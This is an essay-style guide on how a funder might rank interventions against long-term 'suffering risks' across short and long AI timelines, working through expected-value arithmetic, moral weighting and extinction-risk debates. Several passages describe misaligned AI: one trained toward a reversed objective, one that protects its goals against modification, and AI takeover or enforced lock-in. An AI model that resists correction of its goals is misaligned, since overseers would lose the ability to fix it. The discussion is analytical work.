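# How to compare interventions for reducing long-term suffering under different AI timeline assumptions

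## The choice to be made, and the ideas it rests on

Some philanthropists and researchers work to prevent very large amounts of suffering in the long-term future, most of which would occur after everyone now alive has died. A funder in this field might have a fixed sum to spend on technical research into what AI systems aim for, campaigns to change social norms (for instance, about which beings deserve moral concern), measures to keep cruel people from gaining power, or training researchers so that the field is larger and better informed in fifteen years. The funder's advisers agree that advanced AI matters a great deal to all four kinds of work, but disagree about whether it is three years away or thirty.

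That disagreement can change the ranking. A research field that needs fifteen years to mature does little about an event in year three. Technical work on today's AI systems may help a lot if the event comes in year three, but very little if it comes in year thirty and engineers build AI quite differently by then. The advisers may also disagree about how bad the outcomes would be and whether one of the four projects could make things worse.

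### What an s-risk is

The field aims to reduce s-risks, short for suffering risks. *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) gives the standard definition of s-risks as "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means relative to expected future suffering, so the threshold changes with that expectation. The definition counts only suffering that someone's actions could still affect, which excludes suffering in parts of the universe that nobody can ever reach.

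In their example, an event creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10³⁵ happy ones. The event is an s-risk even though happy beings outnumber unhappy ones by ten billion to one. It is not an existential risk, the older term for a risk that would end intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently cut off most of its potential.

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, instead require that the suffering vastly exceed all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far. If expected future suffering is enormous, an event could meet this definition and still account for only a small fraction of the total, so it would not meet the relative definition. The relative definition is more useful for ranking projects because the funder wants to know how much of the problem a project removes.

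Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk arises when an efficient way to achieve a goal causes a lot of suffering as a side effect, and whoever is pursuing the goal doesn't care enough to avoid it. One of Baumann's examples is an advanced AI system that predicts what other agents will do by running huge numbers of simulated minds that can suffer. Philosophers still dispute whether digital minds could suffer. Factory farming causes suffering in the same way, but Baumann does not count it as an s-risk because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today.

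An agential s-risk is one that somebody intends. For example, a sadistic dictator might use advanced technology to cause suffering when nobody is left to stop him. A natural s-risk occurs without a powerful agent. Wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and this would be a natural s-risk if lives like theirs were common on many planets. If humans had carried wildlife to those planets, Baumann would class the suffering as an incidental s-risk instead.

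Baumann finds natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds, because astronomers have seen no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. This suits the funder, since incidental and agential s-risks result from decisions, and all four projects try to influence decisions. But he also warns that his examples are informed guesses and that together they might cover only a small fraction of all s-risks, so a project that prevents one vivid scenario may reduce the total risk very little.

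### Why AI is at the centre

Most of these scenarios require an agent that can act on a far larger scale than present civilisation, and AI could plausibly be that agent. DiGiovanni points out in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that AI labour grows by copying code, which no human workforce can match, and that AI does not have the limits of a biological brain. Such a system could cause suffering without being cruel. The Center on Long-Term Risk article describes an indifferent one that builds factories, worker machines and simulations in pursuit of some unrelated goal. If some of those processes suffer, nothing in its objectives weighs against running them, so it would run them even for a slight gain.

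An AI that pursues a goal for its own sake also has a reason to protect that goal. It judges every plan by its current goal, including plans to modify itself or build a successor, so it will usually judge building a successor with a different goal to be a bad plan. Human rulers change their minds, grow old and die, but copies of a program can run unchanged for as long as people or machines maintain the hardware.

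Scale and stability together can produce lock-in, where a state of the world, such as a fixed set of AI objectives, persists for a very long time. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, explains how a dominant power might cause lock-in deliberately. The power would train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it authority over the machines that do the work of police and army. It would store copies of the AI in several places so that no single accident could destroy them all, and periodically reload the original to check whether the working versions had drifted.

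The rulers of such a world might still be able to change course but never do so. MacAskill counts that as a central case of lock-in, so he prefers a definition that does not depend on whether escape is possible. Under that definition, which he takes from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, there is real uncertainty before a lock-in about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-negligible probability. Any work the funder supports to influence a feature of the world therefore has to take effect before that feature is locked in.

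How likely any of this is remains an open question. In his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this century is decisive, and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is more confident, and personally estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future turns out to be.

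It also matters whose objectives would persist, because training can produce objectives that designers did not intend. Developers choose a measure of success rather than writing out an AI's goals, and an automatic procedure adjusts the system until it scores well. The measure may be a poor one, the code may contain an error, or the system may learn to score well by pursuing something else. DiGiovanni reports a low-stakes case from 2019 in which OpenAI researchers meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated badly, but a bug made it maximise those outputs. The bug reversed the intended objective, which is worse than replacing it with an unrelated one. This is why people worry about near misses, in which an AI has almost the right objectives and causes more suffering than an AI with unrelated objectives would.

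### Expected value

None of these outcomes is certain, so the funder needs a way to compare a small chance of doing a lot with a good chance of doing a little. The usual tool is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. Take some invented numbers. A project has a 2% chance of preventing 1,000 units of suffering and a 98% chance of preventing none. Its expected value is

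0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 0 = 20 units.

A rival project that is certain to prevent 15 units ranks lower, although it would do more good 98 times out of 100. Small changes in the assumptions reverse this ranking. If the risky project's chance of success is 1% instead of 2%, its expected value falls from 20 units to 10. If the chance stays at 2% but the project does slight harm when it fails, say 10 units, its expected value falls to 10.2 (20 − 9.8). No one can measure the difference between a 2% and a 1% chance of averting something that has never happened, so a ranking of this kind needs testing before anyone spends money on the basis of it.

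In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) accepts expected value but worries that there is a fine line between taking it seriously and Pascalian reasoning. In Pascalian reasoning, a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweighs everything else, even when there is little reason to believe in it.

### What an AI timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a stated AI event, such as the full automation of AI research. People often leave out the event. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone will be able to score the forecast "AGI 2027", compares that forecast with two others. "AGI 2027" comes from the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026*, which does not define AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project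 gives 2028 for an automated coder, meaning AI that can take over the programming at an AI company. The expert panel LEAP has a median of 2050 for AGI, which it defines as AI that outperforms experts in the top tenth at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the human cost.

Much of the 23-year gap between these forecasts may come from different definitions of AI, since an automated coder could exist for years before any system met LEAP's definition. A funder who hears "AI by 2028" should ask what that AI would be able to do.

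A timeline also assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Suppose two advisers both give 2040 as their median date for the full automation of AI research, meaning they think it as likely as not to have happened by then. One gives a 5% chance of its happening by 2030 and the other gives 30% (the numbers are again invented). They ought to fund quite different programmes, even though their medians are the same.

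Serious opinion on AI timelines currently varies widely. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that some experts think superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability, may arrive as soon as 2027. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI experts had underestimated progress, and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated it by more. Company leaders had overestimated it slightly. On this evidence, the three-year scenario deserves real weight. But 18 months of progress cannot show how long the remaining steps will take, so we keep the thirty-year scenario too.

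Some of the field's advice was written when AI progress looked slower. To support the claim that AI is urgent, DiGiovanni cited a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Their median estimate for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2059.

### Three premises, each in dispute

The case for putting s-risks ahead of other causes rests on premises that DiGiovanni's guide sets out roughly as follows:

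1. People ought to focus on the long-term future, because doing so could affect a large majority of the beings who matter morally, and because it is feasible to affect them predictably for the better.
2. Reducing the expected amount of intense suffering is a fundamental moral responsibility, and several credible moral views place it among the top long-term priorities.
3. The most effective way to reduce that suffering is to aim at avoiding the worst plausible outcomes.

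Critics of the long-term focus mostly dispute that it is feasible. They argue that later generations can undo what people do now and will know more. Baumann adds that if the future is very big, a vast number of individuals will shape it, and each person's influence might shrink by exactly enough to offset the larger stakes, unless people today hold some exceptional position. Another objection is cluelessness, which means having no adequate grounds for saying whether an act's total long-run effects are good or bad.

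The standard reply is that if the world is about to enter a state it will not leave (lock-in), the funder has to predict events only up to that point. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill also argues against people who think it hopeless to predict which futures are better but make an exception for preventing AI takeover. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build a civilisation of its own, so he concludes that calling a takeover bad in the long run already requires judging which civilisation is better, the kind of judgement these sceptics rule out. Both replies have force, but the first depends on the claim that lock-in is coming, and the funder must still work out which of the possible lasting states are bad.

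How much priority to give suffering is partly a moral question. Classical utilitarians, as Sotala and Gloor describe them, may consider 10²⁰ happy lives exactly as good as 10²⁰ miserable lives are bad, and could accept astronomical suffering in exchange for even greater happiness. On suffering-focused views, that trade is harder to justify or is forbidden. Facts also help determine whether a moral view is downside-focused (in practice, it recommends making bad outcomes less likely) or upside-focused (it recommends making very good futures more likely). Optimists say that few people want to cause harm and that technology makes harm easier to avoid. Pessimists point to factory farming. By DiGiovanni's figures, people killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat from 1970 on, and about 70 billion a year by 2020, while human health improved. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and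 disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) examines suffering, extinction and the loss of positive value together, partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

To support the focus on worst cases, Baumann uses a model with three futures: one free of severe suffering, one with about as much as the present, and one in which an s-risk occurs. Suppose these futures contain 0, 1 and 1,000 units of suffering, which are invented values. A project that moves 10 percentage points of probability from the present-like future to the suffering-free one prevents 0.1 units in expectation. A project that moves a tenth of one percentage point from the s-risk future to the present-like one prevents 0.001 × 999, or about 1 unit, which is ten times as much. The second project prevents more suffering than the first unless its shift falls to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

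I think that last figure is the weakest, because no one knows whether a year of research shifts the probability by a tenth of a percentage point or by a millionth.

DiGiovanni concedes that there is no direct evidence for s-risks and that most agents have little incentive to produce suffering. The worst-case focus also assumes that a few causes account for a large share of expected suffering, which is hard to reconcile with Baumann's own warning that s-risks may come from a broad range of sources, many of them unknown.

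Baumann judges all three premises "plausible, but not unassailable" and endorses moderate versions of them. A funder can do the same. One who is half convinced might give s-risks half the budget, but would still have to choose which of the four projects to fund.

### The order of the comparison

The funder first chooses a moral standard for what counts as a better outcome, because any ranking of projects depends on one. The funder then lists the interventions, states how each would reduce suffering, and looks more closely at work on what AI systems aim for, where a project that almost succeeds may do harm. Next, the funder turns the AI forecasts into a few weighted scenarios, estimates what each intervention is worth if AI comes early or late, and combines the estimates. Because the resulting ranking will rest on guesses, the funder then finds which guesses would overturn it if changed, and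 decides how to choose where no estimate can be trusted. Finally, the funder divides the money between interventions and over the years, and reviews what the comparison has left unsettled.

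## Decide what counts as a better outcome

The funder needs a moral standard that specifies how much happiness would make up for a given amount of suffering, and how both compare with a future in which nobody exists. Without such a standard, the advisers could agree on every forecast and still rank the four projects in opposite orders.

Imagine a future in which 99% of a vast population live very well and 1% live in constant misery. One way to score it is

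V = H − k × S

where H is the total happiness in that future, S is the total suffering, and k is the weight the funder gives to a unit of suffering. An empty future scores zero. If the happy lives are as good as the miserable ones are bad, this future scores 99 − k for every hundred lives. A funder who sets k at 1 would call it wonderful, and one who sets k at 200 would prefer an empty universe. The break-even value is 99.

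### Which theories lead to which view

A high k usually makes a view downside-focused, but other features can too. DiGiovanni distinguishes weighted views, on which only a much larger gain in good things can justify added suffering, from lexical views, on which nothing can justify a net increase in the worst suffering. No finite k describes a lexical view. According to the Asymmetry, creating a miserable person is bad, but creating a happy person is at best neutral. Some people think each extra happy life adds less value than the one before, while each extra miserable life is as bad as the first. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worst off, are generally downside-focused too.

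Classical utilitarians, who set k at 1, are often upside-focused, and so are many pluralists, who value things such as knowledge and achievement alongside happiness. Someone can be upside-focused without thinking happiness matters more than suffering if they think very good futures are easier to bring about than very bad ones are to prevent.

One rough rule among suffering-focused writers is that a weighted view becomes clearly downside-focused at a k somewhere between 100 and 1,000, where k compares extreme suffering with the best happiness technology could produce. That comparison is hard to make because nobody has experienced either extreme. Most people would say the worst pain they can imagine is stronger than the best pleasure, but this may only reflect how we evolved. An animal that could switch on bliss at will would stop looking for food, so natural selection would have favored animals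 that rarely felt it, but future minds might not have that limit.

The main argument against a low k is what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. For any finite k, a world of wonderful lives with no suffering counts as worse than a world where even more people live in unrelieved agony, if the second world also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Raising k from 1 to 100 doesn't avoid this conclusion, because the second world then just needs 100 times as many of those people.

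A lexical view avoids this result, but it requires a line between suffering that happiness can outweigh and suffering that it can't. Two pains that feel almost the same could fall on opposite sides of that line. Philosophers who work on population ethics, the study of how to value creating new lives, haven't agreed on an answer, so a funder may reasonably be unsure about k.

### Why the scale of the worst futures matters

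DiGiovanni borrows an argument from Lukas Gloor. Like Baumann's three-future model, it concludes that preventing the worst futures should come before perfecting the ordinary ones. In the example, 10% of possible futures are "business as usual", in which life on Earth continues indefinitely as it is now, with poverty, disease and factory farms. In another 10%, a civilisation spreads through space and creates astronomical suffering with almost no happiness. One project would turn every business-as-usual future into an Earth-sized paradise. Another would cut the chance of astronomical suffering by one percentage point, so that business as usual happens instead.

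Invented amounts show how the comparison works. Business as usual contains 1 unit of suffering and 1 of happiness, and the Earth-sized paradise contains 2 of happiness. The astronomical-suffering future contains a million units of suffering. A third project, added for contrast, moves one percentage point of probability from business as usual to a paradise that spans galaxies and contains a million units of happiness. The table gives each project's expected gain, rounded. The numbers can be compared only within a column.

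| Project | Only suffering counts | k = 100 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect all business-as-usual futures | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Cut astronomical suffering by one point | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Make the vast paradise one point likelier | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Perfecting the ordinary futures does far worse than the one-point cut in every column. The ranking would be the same with a figure much smaller than a million. If only suffering counts, the one-point cut is better whenever the terrible future contains more than 11 times as much suffering as business as usual, because 0.01 × (11 − 1) = 0.1.

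The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise that the future could be far worse than the present. DiGiovanni supports this premise by pointing out that, as far as anyone knows, no civilisation is yet settling space on a large scale and creating minds that vastly outnumber those on Earth-like planets. The premise would be much weaker if nobody ever settled space. The example also assumes a 10% chance of the terrible future, and the size of the cut is as much a guess as it was in Baumann's model.

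The moral views disagree about the last two rows. At k = 100 the one-point cut is worth a hundred times as much as the vast paradise, but at k = 1 they tie, and a classical utilitarian would have to ask which is easier to achieve. Even a classical utilitarian may lean towards preventing bad outcomes if they are pessimistic about the future. One suffering-focused guess is that a nearly perfect galactic civilisation is about 40 times less likely than one with much less happiness. That is a personal judgement, and optimists would give very different odds.

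### When the same work is good on one view and bad on another

The choice of k can also change whether a project does good or harm. The clearest case is work to prevent human extinction.

Most moral views count preventing extinction as plainly good, but on a strongly downside-focused view, work that only makes survival more likely could increase expected suffering. Almost all the suffering in the example above comes from a civilisation that has spread through space, which humanity can't do if it goes extinct. If humanity survived, it might relieve suffering on other planets, but the universe looks empty, so there may be little to relieve.

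This reasoning concerns nuclear war and engineered pandemics. AI takeover is different because an AI that displaced humanity could settle space itself. Suffering-focused writers tend to think alignment work is good overall if it guards against near misses.

Most nuclear or biological catastrophes would probably leave survivors, who could rebuild. One suffering-focused estimate is that about 80–93% of large catastrophes would only delay space settlement. This estimate is based on conversations with researchers who had studied recovery from collapse, not on a model. The delay hardly matters, since galaxies last for billions of years. It matters more whether the rebuilt civilisation would cause more suffering than ours.

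We can calculate how much worse a rebuilt civilisation would have to be if we assume that any civilisation that survives or recovers eventually settles space. Let D be the expected suffering if ours does so, and r × D the expected suffering if a rebuilt one does. If 93% of catastrophes end in recovery, a catastrophe leads to 0.93 × r × D on average, so preventing it reduces expected suffering only if r is more than about 1.08. With 80% recovery, r must be more than 1.25. So for this funder, preventing nuclear war reduces expected long-run suffering only if a rebuilt civilisation would produce at least 8% more suffering than ours, or perhaps at least 25% more if recovery is less likely.

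I doubt anyone can judge that to within 25%. Survivors might have harsher values and more hostile neighbours. But a shortage of fossil fuels would slow their technological progress, which might spread power more evenly. Those who favour the 80–93% figure lean, with little confidence, towards thinking recovery would make things worse, but not by enough to justify prevention on suffering grounds alone.

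None of this justifies trying to make extinction more likely, and suffering-focused writers argue firmly against it. Almost everyone wants humanity to survive, and caring about suffering does not remove the duty to respect other people's lives and plans. An attempt that fell short of extinction could leave a damaged civilisation with higher s-risks, and it would discredit everyone who works to reduce suffering. The moral view behind it might also be mistaken, and after extinction nobody would be left to correct the error. For a downside-focused funder, this means leaving work on extinction risk to others and looking for projects that improve the future if humanity survives.

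### The case that preventing extinction is good

Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that reducing extinction risk ranges from neutral on some moral views to extremely positive on others. They first estimate the value of a future in which humanity spreads through space much as it is today, taking its farmed and wild animals along. The estimate is positive if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, but negative if they use the square root of that number, which gives small wild animals more weight. They therefore don't rely much on this extrapolation.

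Brauner and Grosse-Holz's main argument is about what powerful future agents will want. Those agents might value what we would value after long reflection, or things we are neutral about, but they are unlikely to want exactly what we would find terrible. If so, they will put far more resources into deliberately creating good things than bad ones. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that indifferent agents could still cause great suffering as a side effect, and that human settlement of space may look bad on strongly suffering-focused views.

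They have further arguments for people who hold such views. If humans die out, another species or an alien civilisation might settle the same region of space, and its values would probably be further from ours. Someone who thinks human settlement would be bad should therefore expect alien settlement to be worse, which makes human survival look less bad. Survival might matter less to someone who thinks human settlement would be good, given the chance that aliens would also do some good. This argument affects pessimists' conclusions more than optimists'. They add that work against extinction often promotes international cooperation and prevents smaller catastrophes.

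Suffering-focused critics reply that future agents could share most people's values and still fill space with misery, because most people want life to spread and accept that this will involve a good deal of suffering. DiGiovanni adds that a truly utopian future may need many conditions to hold at once, while a huge increase in suffering is relatively simple to bring about.

The critics also turn Ana's problem into an inequality. Let p be the probability that someone else settles our region if humans die out, and let x be how many times as much suffering their settlement would cause as ours. Human survival leads to less suffering only if p × x is greater than 1. If p were 20% (an invented figure), their settlement would have to cause more than five times as much suffering as ours. The critics don't think anyone can be confident of that, because there is so little evidence about alien values.

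Another disagreement is over how likely our descendants are to rescue suffering beings elsewhere in the universe. The optimistic calculation assumes they would spend 40 times as much on helping others, by our lights, as on harming them. The critics think the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. With that change alone, the expected harm is larger than the expected relief. Pilz, Bergman and colleagues likewise argue that reducing extinction risk could do more harm than good in expectation.

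I think the case for positive expected value is convincing for upside-focused funders but unsettled for strongly downside-focused ones. A project with positive expected value can still be a worse use of money than the alternatives.

All of this counts only welfare. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, Fanciullo describes theorists who think extinction would also be bad because humanity's existence is valuable in itself. A funder who agrees would need to add a term for that value to the formula.

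### What if someone else would use the same resources?

The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, proposed in 2025, extends the point about aliens. It holds that little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because other civilisations would use most of the same resources and create about as much value with them. Its proponents estimate that others would recover at least 84% of the resources, and assume that they would create 90% as much value per unit. Multiplying the two gives about 0.75, so about a quarter of the value of a human space civilisation would be lost if it never came to exist.

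This cuts the value of making human settlement more likely by 75%, which changes the ranking. In the proponents' model, work on nuclear and biological risk falls from 56% to 14% of the value of the best option if the prospects for aligning AI are good, and from 26% to 6% if they are poor. In both cases, the best option is to raise the chance that a civilisation from Earth is well aligned if it settles space. Work to stop a misaligned AI from settling space rises from no value to 56% of the value of the best option if alignment prospects are good, because such an AI would take resources from civilisations that might use them better.

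The proponents assume classical utilitarianism, but the hypothesis also matters to a downside-focused funder. If others would take 84% of the resources and cause as much suffering with them as humans would, human extinction would prevent only 16% of the suffering. If they would cause 20% more suffering per unit of resources than humans would, p × x would exceed 1 and human survival would reduce suffering overall. This treats the 84% as p, which is close enough for a rough check.

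These figures are highly speculative. The 84% depends on models of how common other civilisations are, and nobody has observed one. It also depends on a disputed decision theory in which your decision counts as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere decide. The 90% is a guess. The hypothesis is a good reason to test a ranking at several values of p, but I wouldn't cut a nuclear-risk budget by three-quarters because of it.

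### Choosing when unsure, or when others disagree

A funder who can't settle on one moral view can assign a probability to each and use those probabilities to average each project's scores. Suppose project A scores +10 on a downside-focused view and −8 on an upside-focused one. Project B scores +6 and +5, and project C scores −2 and +10. These numbers are invented. If the funder gives each view a 50% chance of being right, the averages are 1 for A, 5.5 for B and 4 for C. Project B has the highest average even though neither view ranks it first, and it stays highest as long as the probability of the downside-focused view is between about 38% and 76%.

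The averages are meaningful only if a point on one view is worth the same as a point on the other, and nobody knows how to check that. A view that assigns enormous numbers to everything could dominate the result even if the funder barely believes it. One alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each view gets delegates in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain over what to do. Another is to divide the budget between the views.

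Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the option value of preventing extinction is small. This is the value of letting survivors work out the right moral view later and act on it, and some people think it makes uncertainty a reason to prevent extinction. Careful, well-meaning descendants could decide not to settle space, but if they did settle it, that would probably go fairly well anyway. Indifferent or malicious rulers would cause most of the harm, and they would not stop to reflect. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% range from −0.9 to 0.9, option value is 0.07.

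Even a funder with no moral doubts has a reason to look for common ground. DiGiovanni gives the example of one group lobbying governments against space exploration while another lobbies for it. Their efforts cancel out, and both groups would do better by agreeing on something they both want.

*Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* (Ajantaival, 2025, Center for Reducing Suffering) compares the long-term future to a lottery in which some tickets lead to s-risks. Preventing extinction adds tickets, which people may or may not want, depending on their values. Reducing s-risks improves the existing tickets, which nearly everyone can support as long as it isn't done through extinction. Ajantaival also suggests addressing causes shared by several kinds of disaster, such as fanaticism, escalating conflict and a narrow sense of who deserves moral concern. This helps a funder who is unsure which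 disaster is most likely, and it makes allies easier to find.

Ajantaival acknowledges that trade-offs remain. Popular causes also tend to have other funders already. DiGiovanni makes this point about political polarisation, which many people try to reduce without having heard of s-risks. Common ground is a good reason to prefer one of two similar projects, but it doesn't mean the more popular one prevents more suffering.

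### What to write down

Before comparing any projects, the funder should write down:

- what counts as good or bad in itself, and whether animals and possible digital minds are included;
- the value of k, what kinds of happiness and suffering it compares, and whether any suffering is too bad for happiness to outweigh;
- whether creating a happy life is good or merely neutral, and whether human survival has value of its own;
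- who might settle space if humans don't, how likely that is, and how their civilisation would compare with ours;
- the probability given to each moral view, and the rule for combining them;
- what the funder will not do whatever the sums come to, including anything meant to make extinction more likely;
- how much expected suffering reduction the funder would give up for a project that people with other values also support.

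## List the interventions and how each is supposed to work

Once the funder has written down a moral standard, they can list the interventions. An intervention is a kind of work that someone can fund or do, together with an explanation of how it would reduce suffering. "Raising awareness of digital minds" isn't an intervention yet, because it leaves out who will become aware, what they will do differently, and why that would still matter in a hundred years.

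### Write each option as a chain

The funder can answer those questions by describing each option as a chain of four links: an activity, a near-term change, a state that persists, and the suffering averted. For a campaign to ban running simulated minds that might suffer, the activity is drafting the law and lobbying for it. The near-term change is that several countries adopt it. The state that persists is a permanent rule, which those countries build into the AI systems that later enforce their laws. The suffering averted is whatever those minds would have experienced if they had been run.

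Any link can break. Suppose the campaign has a 20% chance of winning the law, the law has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent rule, and the rule has a 50% chance of stopping the simulations, since officials might decide that the programs aren't really minds. With these invented figures, the whole chain holds with probability

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or one chance in a hundred.

DiGiovanni takes two tests from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and applies them to whatever an intervention tries to change. That target must be contingent, meaning that it depends on what people do in the near term, and persistent, meaning that it doesn't easily change later.

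The contingency test matters here because the law might pass without the campaign. If it had a 15% chance of doing so, the campaign adds only 5 percentage points, and the campaign's chance of making the difference falls from one in a hundred to one in four hundred.

How long the law needs to last depends on the AI timeline. If its chance of repeal is 5% each year (also invented), it has an 86% chance of lasting three years but only a 21% chance of lasting thirty. If lock-in comes in year three, the law only has to survive until then. So the advisers who disagree about when AI will arrive will also disagree about whether a fragile law is worth having.

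For each option, the funder should also note the type of s-risk it addresses, how long it takes to produce results, and its closing date, after which it can no longer affect the outcome it targets. The funder should then note the most plausible backfire, a way the work could increase the suffering it is meant to reduce. The times to results below are rough judgements.

### Norms and wider moral concern

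An s-risk can happen only if the agents who hold most of the power don't care enough to prevent it. DiGiovanni therefore thinks that strengthening concern about severe suffering might make every kind of s-risk less likely. Some advocates argue directly for giving priority to severe suffering. Others argue against retribution, the idea that wrongdoers deserve to suffer beyond what deterrence or rehabilitation requires. A third group works on moral circle expansion, getting people to take seriously the interests of more kinds of beings, including animals and digital minds.

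Moral circle expansion is supposed to work through campaigns that change laws and company policies. The resulting changes in attitudes then shape what people ask of advanced AI, so fewer digital minds end up in forced labour or painful experiments. This mostly addresses incidental s-risks. DiGiovanni compares these risks with slavery, where slaveholders generally wanted the work and permitted the suffering because they gave the victims no moral weight. Wider moral concern might also lead future people to help wild animals on other planets, which would reduce natural s-risks.

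Public attitudes usually take decades to shift, though a handful of AI companies could adopt a norm within a year or two. The opportunity ends when someone locks in the values that advanced AI will protect.

A campaign could most plausibly backfire if people who come to value new kinds of minds create far more of them. As an invented example, suppose that without a campaign people would create 100 digital minds, 10 of them miserable. With a campaign, they would treat such minds better but create 300, of which 12 would be miserable. The share of miserable minds would fall from 10% to 4%, but their number would rise. The funder should therefore ask how a campaign would affect the number of minds as well as their treatment. A near miss would also do more damage if developers had trained the AI to care about many kinds of beings.

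Promoting suffering-focused ethics risks provoking opponents to promote the opposite view, and the two campaigns could cancel out like the rival lobbies over space exploration. Some converts may also misunderstand the world and try to minimise suffering by whatever means seem best to them. DiGiovanni prefers advocacy that open-minded people with other values would welcome, such as publicising thought experiments that philosophers have neglected.

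### Should moral circle expansion come before alignment?

In *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*, Anthis (2018) tentatively ranked moral circle expansion above AI alignment, by which he meant making an advanced AI behave as its designers want. He had co-founded Sentience Institute, a think tank that studies how to widen the moral circle.

In his view, alignment work mainly makes it more likely that a civilisation exists, while moral circle expansion makes whatever civilisation exists better. He puts the expected value of the far future close to zero, so he sees little gain in making a future civilisation more likely. Powerful beings have always used weaker ones, and he expects them to keep doing so for labour, experiments, entertainment and threats. He accepts that the moral circle has tended to expand and will probably reach animals like elephants. He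 worries more about minds that attract no sympathy, such as a sentient program that mines asteroids and has no face. He also thinks moral circle expansion is badly neglected.

Anthis says most of this rests on intuition, and that the best counterargument is that technical research may be more tractable than social change. He leaves out AI work aimed specifically at preventing astronomical suffering. For a downside-focused funder, that work is the more important alternative, so his ranking wouldn't be enough to decide what to fund even if it were right.

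One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay *Why I prioritize moral circle expansion* argued that alignment is the best place to influence future values, because the designers of a powerful AI have something closer to a clean slate, while campaigners must work through faulty institutions. Another warned against campaigns aimed at AI researchers, because if an AI gave equal weight to the preferences of every human and every chicken, the chickens' preferences would outweigh the humans', which might increase the risk of human extinction.

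The second reader also thought much of the project seemed arbitrary, and asked why small computational processes would deserve concern but not very large ones, such as evolution. A defender answered that this makes advocacy more important. If better science can't settle which minds matter, scientific progress won't automatically lead to wider concern, so the outcome is contingent, in DiGiovanni's terms.

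The clean-slate reply is a good reason to care about AI design, but it doesn't make moral concern less important, because an AI that does what its designers want will neglect the beings they neglect. The reply suggests moving some advocacy from the general public to the people who build AI, since the worry about chickens applies most directly to them. It's also unclear whether activism drove the past expansion of moral concern. If rising prosperity was the main cause, campaigns will add less than the historical record seems to suggest.

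### Keeping malevolent people from power

A sadistic ruler with advanced AI is the standard example of an agential s-risk. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, define malevolent people as those with clearly elevated levels of at least some of the four Dark Tetrad traits (Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism). *What is malevolence?* defines malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it.

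Althaus and Baumann's main proposal is a test for malevolence that candidates can't cheat. Psychologists would develop it, and parties and companies would use it to screen candidates for powerful jobs, so that no malevolent person is in charge when lock-in comes. Current tests mostly use interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass. Reports from former colleagues would be harder to fake, and brain scans harder still. The best-known psychopathy checklist also mixes cruelty and lack of guilt with impulsiveness, but Althaus and Baumann think that cruel people with good self-control are probably the most dangerous. Such people rarely appear in studies of prisoners or patients.

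Even a good test would wrongly flag many people, because few candidates are malevolent. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, and the test is right 95% of the time for both malevolent and other candidates (both figures are invented). It would catch 19 of the 20 but also flag 49 of the other 980, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags would be innocent. That might be acceptable if a flag led only to a closer look, as in the background checks for a top-secret security clearance, which the two writers use as a comparison.

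Misuse is the most likely way for this to backfire. A government could use an official test to label its opponents psychopaths. Althaus and Baumann also discuss selecting embryos against malevolent traits if genetic enhancement happens anyway, but warn that a regime could use the same technique to select against rebelliousness.

Better questionnaires and hiring rules might take three to ten years to have an effect, and reliable brain-based tests would probably take longer. Screening does nothing once a malevolent ruler controls AI that can replace the police and army. It could help sooner inside AI companies, because some proposed methods for aligning AI depend on feedback from a few people, which would give them enormous influence.

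The evidence supports only moderate confidence. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, but Althaus and Baumann point out that historians may look harder for them in leaders who did great harm. They call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers, such as great-power war, fairly weak. They also concede that much of political philosophy already concerns keeping power out of the wrong hands, and that people have probably found many of the best political measures. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, recommends the problem only "sometimes" in its profile *Risks from malevolent actors*, because it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities there than in its top problems.

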